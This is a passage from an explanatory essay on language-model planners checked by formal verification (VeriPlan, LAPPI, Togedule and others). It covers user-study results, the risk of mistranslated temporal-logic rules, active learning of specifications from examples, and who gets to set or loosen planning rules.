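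People also often don't know what they want until they see a plan. One VeriPlan participant grouped the plans on the screen and put those with meetings after a workout under "less favored", because the participant disliked being sweaty in meetings. That preference is easy to write as a rule once someone has noticed it. "Leave me in a good mood for the guests" is harder to write as a rule, because a good mood isn't an event in the plan.

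Conversation can help with the first problem. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trip planner in which a language model talks with users about their vague wishes and turns them into candidate places, preference scores and constraints for a solver. In a user study, the resulting plans were better than those from a conventional approach and from prompting alone. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting scheduler that lets people revise their preferences after seeing the proposed times.

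In VeriPlan, the writer can untick one rule and leave the rest alone. A reward model could learn from her choices between plans that she likes calm evenings, even if she never says so, but it doesn't store that preference as a rule she can read or delete. If she changes her mind, she has to supply new comparisons and retrain the model, which may also change how it judges other plans.

### What the twelve participants thought

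Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people, with an average age of 25, through university mailing lists. Each participant worked on two of three scenarios: the hospital, the weekly schedule and a dinner with several dishes. In each scenario, they tried four versions of the system in random order and rated them on seven-point scales. The table gives p-values for comparisons with the full system, which always had the higher rating. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good.

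| Version | Quality of output | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | Not significant | 0.047 | Not significant |
| No review of rules | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Ease of use didn't differ significantly. The benefit seems to come mainly from letting people correct the rules. The version without that review still had the model checker, but it fell short of the full version at least as clearly as GPT-4 alone did. Five participants gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had mistranslated their wishes and they couldn't fix this. The evidence for the sliders is much weaker, though seven people considered them important for flexible tasks such as scheduling.

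These are all opinions. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the translations were correct or how often approved plans did what users wanted. One participant said the rigid boundaries "felt like it was getting better accuracy", but the study didn't measure accuracy. The study also used GPT-4, which is a weak planner by current standards, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors for the checker to find.

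Some participants misunderstood the sliders. Four didn't know what effect a given percentage had. Six tried to direct GPT-4's attention by tightening the rules it kept breaking and relaxing those it already followed. Tightening a rule may help, since the checker then tests it more often and GPT-4 gets more feedback about it. But relaxing a rule GPT-4 already follows mainly removes protection, because a later plan could break that rule unnoticed.

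### Approving a rule that means something else

Users see the English version of a rule, while the checker uses the formula. Among Lee and colleagues' published templates is the wish to pick up the children from school at 4 p.m. on weekdays. The most sensible reading of its formula is

G(weekday ∧ 4 p.m. → F pickup)

This formula requires that whenever it is 4 p.m. on a weekday, a pickup happens then or at some later time, so a single pickup on Friday evening satisfies it for the whole week. Another template is meant to put playtime after the pickup, but its formula requires only that both happen. If GPT-4 translates these formulas back into the sentences the user had in mind, the user will tick those sentences.

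VeriPlan translates both the rules and the plan for the checker, but the review covers only the rules. If the plan's translation puts a meeting on the wrong day, the checker could approve a plan that differs from the one on the screen. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) describes this risk in its prompt for translating scheduling problems: "a single wrong duration or machine silently produces a valid-looking but wrong answer".

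Showing people the formulas wouldn't necessarily help. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. People chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid rules but wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Replacing the symbols with English made no significant difference.

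VeriPlan's users have an easier task when they check whether one English sentence matches what they want. But they also have to judge whether the ticked rules together cover everything that matters, which is closer to what Siu and colleagues tested.

### Learning a rule from examples

People may find it easier to judge an example than a rule. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a program that has a teacher judge whether traces are acceptable, one at a time. The program starts with a few labelled traces and lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels. It selects one of the smallest and compares it with a rival formula.

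To choose a question, the program looks for a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids. The teacher's answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, along with any others that contradict it. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops one of them without asking.

Suppose the writer wants "coffee before writing". The program's guess might require only one coffee before the first session, while the rival formula requires a fresh coffee before every session. Instead of asking her to read the formulas, the program could show her a day of coffee, writing, tennis and more writing. If she accepts that day, the rival formula is wrong.

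Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules. When the program compared its guess with all rivals, it always found a formula equivalent to the right one. The program needed 16.2 labels on average when events could come in any order, and 12.5 in simulated environments that limited what could happen. Both figures include ten initial traces. The smallest rules took 10.6 labels and the largest 20.9. This is efficient because the program generated about 3.9 million formulas for the largest rules, and halving that number until one is left takes about 22 steps.

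However, a simulated teacher with access to the right rule, not a person, answered these questions, and it made no mistakes. Since the program permanently removes every formula that contradicts a label, one wrong answer from a person would eliminate the right rule. The experiments also assumed that the size of the rule was known to within one symbol.

The teacher can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16% when the program used them to narrow its search. Wrong hints used this way could exclude the right rule, and the program found it in only 74 or 58 of 100 runs, depending on the kind of hint. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used hints only to decide which rival rules to compare first.

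Random testing is a poor substitute for well-chosen questions. If a finished rule agrees with the teacher on 60 random traces, one can be 95% confident that it misjudges at most about 5% of such traces, since ln(20)/60 ≈ 0.05. But the remaining errors can occur in the cases that matter. In a version that compared only three rival rules at a time, 135 runs in the simulated environments ended with a wrong rule, and 60 random tests exposed only three of these wrong rules. The writer's rules could likewise fit 60 ordinary days and fail on the day a child is ill.

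### Whose rule is it?

The hospital set the counsellor's one-at-a-time rule, but VeriPlan let her loosen it. One participant set two rules to 100% for patient safety but set the rule that nobody may travel without the counsellor to 70%, and described this as negotiating. VeriPlan doesn't record who made a rule, so it treats a safety protocol the same way as a preference for morning meetings. Another participant suggested that the system warn users about rules that are too critical to change.

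Even private plans affect other people. A third participant gave "who gets the kids on what days" as an example of something flexible, but the other parent may disagree and has no slider to adjust. In Fouilhé and colleagues' example, the children's sports match takes priority over cooking dinner only because a parent values the match at 3 and dinner at 2.

Soteria gives control to the operator instead. It takes its rules from the company's policy and reuses them for every customer, so a passenger can't loosen the cancellation rules or add a rule of their own. If a passenger says "never book me a connection under an hour", the language model may follow this request, but no formula enforces it.

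When a group schedules a meeting, its members' constraints can conflict. *Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to adapt the meeting times it offers as attendees respond, while an organizer makes the decision. In two experiments with 66 people in total, the tool reduced attendees' mental effort and helped organizers decide faster and better. But attendees and organizers took part in separate experiments, so the results don't show how a group would settle a real conflict.

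VeriPlan could lock the hospital's rules at 100% and let the counsellor adjust the sliders only for her own wishes. That would stop her from trading away the escort rule, but the relatives she escorts would still have no say in the rules or the wishes.
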